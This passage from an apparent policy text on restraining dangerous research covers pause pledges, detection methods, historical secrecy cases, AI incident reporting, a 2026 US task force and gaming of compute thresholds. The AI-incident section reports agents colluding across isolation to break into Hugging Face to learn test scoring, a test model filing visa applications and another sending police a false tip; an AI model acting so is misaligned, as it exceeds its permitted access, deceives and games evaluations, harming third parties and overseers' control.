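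Signing is also riskier than the algebra implies. According to the proposal itself, there is probably no completely safe way to verify someone's work email without the employer finding out. People who walk out could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some now have citizenship or permanent residence. Chinese researchers might face consequences well beyond losing a job.

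AI staff have made a collective threat before, although not over slowing down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days. The staff had an unusually safe alternative because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Staff who pledged to pause would be acting against their financial interests, probably with no job waiting for them. A fund to replace lost wages and pay for immigration lawyers would help, if somebody were willing to finance it.

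According to the proposal, even failure would be useful, because if few people signed, campaigners could argue that researchers won't restrain themselves and that governments must act. But companies could just as easily cite the low numbers as evidence that their staff weren't very worried.

This kind of pressure may also not work for much longer, because the more of the work AI can do, the less a company loses when its researchers walk out. One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer thought the laboratories still needed their staff but agreed that this might be changing. By June 2026, Nolan notes, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase.

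## How dangerous research is found out: intelligence services and unofficial watchers

A researcher who signs a conditional pledge needs a way to verify that people at rival laboratories have stopped work. Regulators and funders need one too.

Penalties also have to be heavier when breaches are less likely to be detected. In Grace's race game, a loss of 5 units could deter a player only if others are sure to notice the breach. If they notice only a quarter of breaches, the loss has to exceed 20 units. Legislatures can make up for poor detection by raising fines and prison terms, but norms can't take away more standing than a scientist has, so they depend even more than laws do on good information.

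Good information can also prevent a race. In the middle range of that game, where suspicion alone can start one, a player who could see that the rival had stopped would have no reason to race.

### Where the information comes from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Equipment, materials and records at a known site | Hidden sites, and the purpose of ordinary-looking work | Staff time, exposure of trade and military secrets |
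| Mandatory reports | Projects and accidents that an organisation has noticed | Whatever it overlooks or conceals | Paperwork, and evidence that others can use against it |
| Espionage | Secret programmes and their leaders' intentions | Small projects that no agency is looking for | Money, privacy, diplomatic trouble |
| Suppliers' records | Who bought what, and how much | What the buyer does with it | Checks on many innocent customers |
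| Whistleblowers | The real purpose of the work, and attempts to hide it | Places where staff are loyal, frightened or uninformed | Careers, and sometimes liberty |
| Outside investigators | Traces in public records, evidence from victims | Work that leaves no public trace | Little public money, but some false alarms |

A government that learns of a secret programme through espionage may be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries have to take the accusation on trust.

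The public learned of He Jiankui's experiment too late to prevent it. In November 2018 Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, found documents about the trial in a Chinese public registry and broke the story. The team had registered the trial only that month, apparently after the gene-edited twins were born. A registry that researchers can fill in afterwards is useless as a warning, but this one did help an outsider discover the experiment.

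### Fission research, 1939–42

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy. If each split also released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted his colleagues to keep their measurements of these neutrons secret from Germany. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on the same question in Paris.

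Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, partly because some related American results were already public. In April they estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but implied that a chain reaction was possible. The American groups then published their own results. Two days after the April paper appeared, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Szilard's plan failed because one group refused, even though only a handful of laboratories could make these measurements.

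A second attempt did better. In June 1940, with Europe at war, the American journal *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, an element formed in making plutonium. British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask the authors to hold them back. Journals recorded when they received each paper and printed many of them after the war, so the authors kept the credit. The committee had no legal power, but scientists complied because they shared its members' fear of Germany and lost little by waiting.

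The results kept secret included Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project also had much less money and lower priority than the American one.

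The government gradually took over what had begun as a request between colleagues. A new federal defence research committee began to supervise uranium work in 1940, and in 1942 the army started the Manhattan Project, which divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. Officials also asked newspapers not to discuss atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government, and set criminal penalties for violations.

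Secrecy about the details of American fission research revealed that there was something to hide. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. In early 1942 he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded, and found that they hadn't. He also found that well-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, a subject that had produced about a hundred papers in 1939. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

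Flerov was right about the American bomb project, but physicists might also have stopped publishing because they were busy with radar. Suppose he had initially thought there was a 20% chance of a project, and that silence was certain if there was one and 10% likely if there wasn't. The silence should then have raised his estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why silence is so revealing in a field where people normally publish a lot. Silence would be weaker evidence in AI, where companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

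Flerov's letter may not have changed much. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow details of the British bomb research in the autumn of 1941, and in September 1942 the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume. Breit's committee could keep a measurement out of a journal, but it could not stop anyone from handing over documents.

### The NSA and cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, few academics in the United States competed with it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and other academics soon joined them in the field. The agency then had to decide what to do about research that anyone could read.

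The NSA's early efforts to restrict cryptography research were clumsy. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that publishing such work might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied having asked him to. In 1978 the government used a law on secret inventions to forbid George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, from discussing a device he had tried to patent. It withdrew the order after his university protested.

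Bobby Inman, the agency's director, then tried to negotiate. He wanted legal authority to review papers before publication, but a study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary scheme in 1981. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes or deletions. A small committee would advise when an author and the agency disagreed, but the author could still publish. Davida sat on the study group and dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage the field.

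Some authors took part, and the NSA seldom objected to what they sent. The agency probably gained an early look at new work and some goodwill, but the scheme did little to restrain the field. Its design resembled that of Breit's committee, but the nuclear physicists had agreed about who the enemy was. Many cryptographers thought strong codes made people safer and suspected the NSA of wanting codes it could break.

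The scheme also couldn't keep a result secret once several people had a copy. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Someone gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who put it online.

The British case gives even less reason to rely on secrecy. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out the basic ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. Diffie, Hellman and others found the same ideas independently within a few years. A code-breaking agency can't keep an idea secret by classifying its own staff's work if outsiders are about to have the same idea.

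### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Countries could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its weapons research, much of it at Biopreparat, an organisation founded around 1974 that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, smallpox and plague.

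In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team that interviewed victims' families. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the site. Independent scientists had been too trusting at first, but they produced the most convincing public evidence once they could visit the city.

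The best information about the programme as a whole came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's size and purpose. British and American inspectors visited four sites in 1991, and their inspections were much more useful because Pasechnik had told them what to look for. They saw equipment that was hard to explain by vaccine work, but their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

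If, as a rough guess, 30,000 people worked in the Soviet programme for 15 years, that makes 450,000 person-years before anyone as senior as Pasechnik came forward. At the same rate, one of 10,000 AI researchers would come forward every 45 years on average. The comparison is more relevant to a secret state project in a country that punishes people for talking than to countries with a free press, where AI researchers often change jobs and talk to journalists. Most people in the Soviet programme also knew only part of it, so many would have had little to report.

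Inspectors might have caught the programme earlier, but the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and often the difference is what the staff intend. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty, arguing that it wouldn't catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

### Suppliers of DNA

A supplier can sometimes notice a dangerous project before the experiment begins. Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. In 2006 *The Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address in London by a supplier that hadn't realised what it was. Several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common checks. The consortium's members have claimed to hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

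A company that follows the standard compares each order with the DNA of dangerous organisms. Specialists look at the matches, and staff check who the customer is and whether the request makes sense. The company can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities. This screening applies to privately funded laboratories, which American funding conditions mostly don't cover.

But the records don't show what the customer intends, and most customers who order DNA from a dangerous virus have a good reason. Suppose a company receives a million orders, one of them malicious, and its software flags that one along with 1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have to examine about 10,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. Checking customers makes this manageable, since a well-known vaccine laboratory needs much less scrutiny than a stranger with no apparent connection to biology.

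The company pays for these checks, but everyone benefits. A manufacturer that checks less can charge less and deliver sooner, so a purely voluntary scheme puts careful firms at a disadvantage. Loke found that large drug companies offset this disadvantage by pressing their suppliers to screen. A law would offset it more reliably, at least within one country.

Suppliers are most useful as watchers when there are few of them and the material is hard to replace. Uranium fits fairly well, because enrichment needs large plants and unusual equipment. Advanced AI chips fit too, since only a few companies can make them.

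### AI incidents and the people who noticed them

An AI company may not know what its own system has done. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

A fuller account came on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. To discover this sort of thing, outsiders need the developer's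 records as well as the victim's, and so far companies have decided who gets access to them.

Anthropic took longer to notice some of its own incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was supposed to use a practice form but submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode in October.

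Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before Anthropic's discovery. A rule that gave companies three days to report an incident after discovering it would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week. To avoid the two-month delay, Anthropic would have had to check its records sooner.

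In mid-October three federal agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". Hoefer explains that these occur when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance asks companies to keep records that nobody can alter undetected, work out what their agents did, find the cause and strengthen controls before restarting. It also covers near-misses, which should help companies learn from a failure before it harms anyone.

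Companies have good reasons not to be fully candid. Hoefer points out that a detailed report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. If reporting reliably leads to a lawsuit, managers may prefer not to investigate thoroughly. But broad immunity would let them admit to carelessness without having to change how they work.

Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes and near-misses confidentially to NASA, which collects the reports for the aviation regulator but cannot punish pilots. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly, but not for a crime or an accident. A similar system for AI could protect prompt reports of near-misses while leaving companies liable for harm to others.

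### Checking limits on AI research

An agreement to stop certain research would need evidence that nobody was doing it. Incident reports don't provide this, because they cover what went wrong in work that a company is allowed to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains one of the more detailed plans for getting such evidence, but acknowledges that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

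The plan starts with tracking AI chips. Governments would find existing ones through suppliers' records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tip-offs and espionage, and follow new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the monitored chips, because they can't yet check them reliably from a distance.

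Chip monitoring wouldn't be enough if research continued. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require no approval for runs below 10^22. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and its makers could train it without telling anyone.

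The drafters therefore want to watch researchers as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to keep track of. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research, just as the missing papers were evidence to Flerov.

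This last check catches only researchers who use their discovery where an inspector can see it. Someone who keeps a new algorithm in a notebook leaves no trace until they use it in a secret training run. The Soviet case also suggests that whistleblowers may be slow to appear in the countries where they are most needed. Combining the checks would probably work better than any single check, and better against large projects than small ones.

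The drafters admit that inspections could expose sensitive information and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom much more. That answer is reasonable if superintelligence is coming soon, but if it isn't, thousands of scientists would live under surveillance to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

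### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which uses his preferred name for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, and to protect Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

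Clayton's three deputies are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials from the NSA and the health department take part. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, who previously coordinated Trump's AI policy, are outside advisers.

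According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on Politico's copy of the task force's charter, Trump's superintelligence task force is to recommend how government and industry should prepare for threats, including those to civil liberties, biosecurity and the water supply. It will review how laboratories tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. It must also consider the effects of overregulation. The charter makes the laboratories ultimately responsible for the risks their models create.

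The task force has more power to ask questions than to give orders. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Gold's (2026) *White House’s AI task force gets to work* reports that the task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on 12 February 2027, although Wiles can extend the work or give it to another agency.

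At that first meeting, the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and how to control AI models and hold people accountable for them. Michael will build the system laboratories will use to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the leaders' warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". But the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

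### Whether one body can both race and restrain

Clayton sees no conflict between leading in AI and making it safe. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries and being first would help the country deal with them (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). He had already rejected a pause on more advanced models in a television interview on 30 September. Asianet Newsable reports him saying that the country had promoted aviation and air safety together, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, had helped companies raise money while protecting investors.

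The financial example is fairly good. The Commission has both aims and does punish companies, but it also has inspectors, legal powers and compulsory disclosure. The aviation example supports his critics at least as much. The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and the agency's critics had long complained that the two duties conflicted. After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, Congress largely removed the duty to promote. Congress had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

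Still, many precautions help a country both compete and stay safe. A laboratory that can't control its AI agents may also be easy for foreign spies to rob, and an AI system that breaks into government websites is bad for everyone. On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said that the task force was considering compulsory incident reports, that he had told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected, and that companies were responsible for what their products did. He also wanted frank discussions that kept the government informed without "holding people back". He may well be strict with companies that hide accidents.

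It is much harder to imagine the task force advising a halt. If its own study found the next generation of models too dangerous to build, halting could mean giving up the lead it exists to protect. Its members would have a strong reason to doubt the finding or look for a less drastic precaution. The Department of Justice has a similar arrangement. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the department announced its own task force on 5 November. This second task force will coordinate AI prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, but it is also meant to safeguard American leadership and advise on laws that encourage innovation.

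Clayton rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. His argument is strongest against a pause by the United States alone, which the international agreement's drafters think might buy only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In a joint pause, each side would need to know whether the other had really stopped. Clayton is in charge of the American intelligence agencies, which would be among the few bodies able to look for a hidden Chinese project. The agencies have also sought a larger part in evaluating advanced AI models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

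## How rules and norms are gamed

Inspectors and intelligence agencies can catch people who break a restraint on research. They are much less help against people who follow its wording but defeat its purpose, because there is no breach to find.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British government tried to slow inflation by limiting how fast banks' interest-bearing deposits could grow. Banks stayed within the limit partly by helping companies borrow in ways that did not appear in the banks' accounts. The official figures improved, but companies went on borrowing. When the government dropped the limit in 1980, much of the hidden lending returned to the banks and the main measure of the money supply jumped.

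Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control people. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which most people know as Goodhart's law.

Regulators can rarely measure the danger of research directly, so they use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes with the danger, such as the name of a microbe or the age of an embryo. A proxy may work well until a restraint gives people a reason to change it.

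Strathern's version is too strong, though. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a country that lowers its total by giving up uranium is further from having a bomb. How well a proxy works as a target depends on whether people can change it without also reducing the danger.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A legislature can avoid proxies by telling people to take reasonable care. Lawyers call this requirement a standard, and reserve "rule" for a precise one, such as a speed limit. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before anyone acts, while a court or an official decides what a standard means afterwards.

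A precise rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out in advance which acts are dangerous, but it costs less to use. Under a standard, everyone has to guess how an official will read it, and the official has to think through each case. The better choice therefore depends on how many cases arise. Suppose studying a type of experiment and writing a precise rule for it costs $2 million, and a standard adds $20,000 in legal advice and hearings to every case. The precise rule is cheaper if there are more than 100 cases.

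Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A clear line helps honest researchers, but it also helps anyone who wants to get as close to it as possible.

A standard is harder to sidestep, but it can deter lawful work. Suppose a researcher would gain 5 units from an experiment but lose 100 if officials later decided it was forbidden. A 5% chance of that decision is enough to make the experiment a bad bet, even if the researcher is sure it is legal. The 2026 American policy on pathogens has this problem because nobody knows what officials will count as a "substantial risk".

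Standards can be gamed too. If a regulator judges reasonable care by what most companies already do, companies have a reason to do little. They can also exaggerate what a precaution would cost. How well a standard works also depends heavily on who applies it, as the suspension of 40 mostly low-risk projects in 2025 suggested.

### What happens around a threshold

A numerical example shows the harm a badly fitting proxy can do. Suppose a country has 1,000 research projects, of which 50 are dangerous. The regulator can't tell which, but knows that dangerous projects tend to have large budgets, so it requires a safety review above a certain budget. The last two columns of the table show the result if reviews start at the bottom of each budget band.

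| Budget | Harmless projects | Dangerous projects | Harmless projects under review | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5 million | 800 | 5 | 950 | 0 |
| $5–10 million | 95 | 10 | 150 | 5 |
| $10–15 million | 45 | 15 | 55 | 15 |
| Over $15 million | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Any threshold will miss some dangerous projects, trigger some needless reviews, or both. Lowering it from $10 million to $5 million catches ten more dangerous projects but adds 95 needless reviews, or 9.5 for each additional dangerous project caught.

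Now suppose the line is at $10 million, and two-thirds of the projects just above it get below it by trimming their budgets slightly or moving part of their spending into a different account. Reviewers no longer see 30 harmless projects and 10 dangerous ones, so they miss 25 of the country's 50 dangerous projects, up from 15.

The regulator would have reason to think, from its records, that things were going well. The number of large projects has fallen from 90 to 50, and half of those under review are dangerous, up from 39%. Someone would have to measure the danger directly to know that the rule had got worse.

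Lowering the threshold to $5 million is now a better trade-off. If researchers don't shrink their projects again, it would catch 20 more dangerous projects and add 125 needless reviews, or about six for each extra dangerous project caught. Shrinking projects again would also be harder, because a $12 million project would have to give up most of its work to fit under $5 million.

This sort of crowding is common. Many French labour rules start to apply when a company has 50 employees, and economists have found a suspiciously large number of companies with 49.

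### Compute and revenue in AI law

AI laws mostly rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

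These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU had delayed other parts of the Act a few days earlier but kept the duties for the largest models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements, including a published safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois legislators also chose a revenue test. A federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations lapsed when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

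A revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion before it had sold anything. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that the computing for a single run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so a company with no revenue could afford several. SB 53 does count the revenue of affiliates, which stops a large company from using a small subsidiary to avoid the rules.

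Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models trained with more than 10^25 operations at about 30 in April 2025, including two above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the European threshold of 10^25 and 81 above the Californian threshold of 10^26. The 90% range for the European threshold is wide, from 103 to 306 models.

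Under Article 51, the Commission must change the threshold when technology makes this necessary. In February 2026 its priorities included a review of the threshold but not work on the broader criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in September.

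It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But falling prices bring more small developers above it, and experience may show that models of that size are fairly harmless, which are both reasons to raise it.

### Becoming more capable below the line

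Deliberately training a slightly smaller model to escape the European rules is worthwhile only when the planned run is just above the threshold. A developer who planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could stop at 9 × 10^24 and lose very little, because the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year and the cut amounts to less than two months of growth. A developer who wanted 10^26 operations would have to give up more than a year and a half of growth, which no leading company is likely to do.

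The more serious problem is that models improve without more training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates the training compute of two models that were close to the frontier in 2025 at about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are below the European threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) had already argued that a small model with well-chosen data can be the best in the world at a particular task.

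Further training of a finished model also helps, and Heim and Koessler report that it can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They nevertheless recommended counting only the main training run, because later work usually took about 1% as much compute and at most about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. That advice is now outdated, since xAI said in 2025 that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the main run. The European and Californian laws count later training, which is the wiser approach.

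Neither law's threshold counts the compute a model uses once it is in service, though a model that spends longer on a problem often gives a better answer. Ord (2025) gives a rough conversion in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, in which each tenfold increase in compute at the time of use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten and perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations.

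Ord cautions that many methods stop helping after a while, however much compute the user adds, and that the gains are largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Running a model at 10,000 times the normal cost is also very expensive. But someone looking for a flaw in a power company's software may need only one good answer.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model could then exceed the threshold for one customer and fall below it for another. The law would have to regulate uses instead of models. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits this would be more complicated and less clear.

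### Why defenders still prefer compute

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler accept much of this but draw different conclusions from it. They describe training compute as a very crude proxy, since compute only roughly predicts ability and ability only roughly predicts harm.

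Their main argument is that a regulator needs to know which models to examine before anyone has built them. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet or count its users. A regulator can therefore tell developers to secure a model against theft while it is still in training. The company that rents out the computers can confirm the compute figure without learning how the model works.

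Compute thresholds also limit the burden of regulation. In 2025 only a few companies could do the largest training runs, and each did one or two a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that critics' alternatives would hurt start-ups by making them pay to test models that almost certainly aren't dangerous.

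Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to determine only who has to report and run tests, and the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs. This is the most convincing part of their case, because it also weakens the motive for gaming. A developer has little reason to shrink a training run just to avoid sending a notice. The draft international agreement would ban training above its upper threshold, so developers would have far more to gain from staying just below it.

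Critics have proposed several replacements or additions, and each has its own weakness.

| Test | Available before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Misses small, efficient models |
| Compute adjusted for better algorithms | Partly | Experts disagree about the adjustment |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | No | A developer may test half-heartedly |
| Number of users | No | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
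| Revenue | Yes | Misses wealthy start-ups |
| A threshold that rises with the frontier | Yes | Releases models that may still be dangerous |

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends thresholds that change over time, additional tests and clearer instructions for counting operations. Cohere develops AI models, so it has a stake in where the thresholds are set, but its point about counting is good. Even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which warns about unclear measurement, describes the thresholds in operations per second, a measure of computer speed, although the laws count total operations.

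A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the number of regulated companies small. It makes sense if society adapts to each generation of models, for example by fixing the software flaws those models can find. It makes much less sense for a model that can help someone design a virus, because that model doesn't become safer when a rival releases a bigger one.

The EU already combines a precise rule with a standard. The Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In principle this covers small, efficient models, but someone has to notice them first, and the Commission has put off revising the criteria for classifying them this way.

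### The 14-day limit and embryo models

Biologists have a much older threshold. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

The committee chose 14 days partly because a faint line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that time, marking where the body will form. By then the embryo can no longer split into twins, and it has not yet begun to develop a nervous system. But people disagreed deeply about when an embryo starts to matter morally, and biology could not settle that. The limit's great advantage was that applying it only required counting days.

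For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in a dish hardly restricted researchers, because they couldn't keep the embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. This is good evidence that a simple numerical limit can restrain researchers who are able to go further.

Then biologists learned to use stem cells to make structures that resemble embryos, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described models that, after about eight days of growth, looked much like a 14-day-old human embryo. The 14-day limit is hard to apply to these models. They have no fertilisation date to count from, and they skip some early stages, so their age in days is a poor measure of how far they have developed.

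A more basic question was whether these models were embryos at all. Australian law defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop, and the regulator there decided that one early kind of model, the iBlastoid, counted as one, so scientists needed a licence to make it. In Britain the usual view was that the statute did not cover embryo models. British scientists and ethicists published a voluntary code in 2024 that requires an oversight committee to review the work and forbids putting a model into a womb.

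Scientists have good reasons to do this research besides avoiding the limit. Human embryos are scarce, and models let scientists study miscarriage and birth defects without using any. If a model could never become a baby, replacing embryos with it may serve the purpose of the limit very well. But scientists who want to avoid the limit also have a reason to insist that their models aren't embryos, and that claim will become less convincing as the models improve.

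Defining an embryo by its potential serves the rule's purpose more directly than counting days, but the definition is hard to apply. The decisive test would be to put an embryo model into a woman's womb, which nearly everyone agrees should be forbidden. Researchers in China put monkey embryo models into monkeys and reported in 2023 that a few early pregnancies began but soon failed. Regulators can learn something about monkeys from this result, but less about the next generation of human models.

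### Gaming a norm

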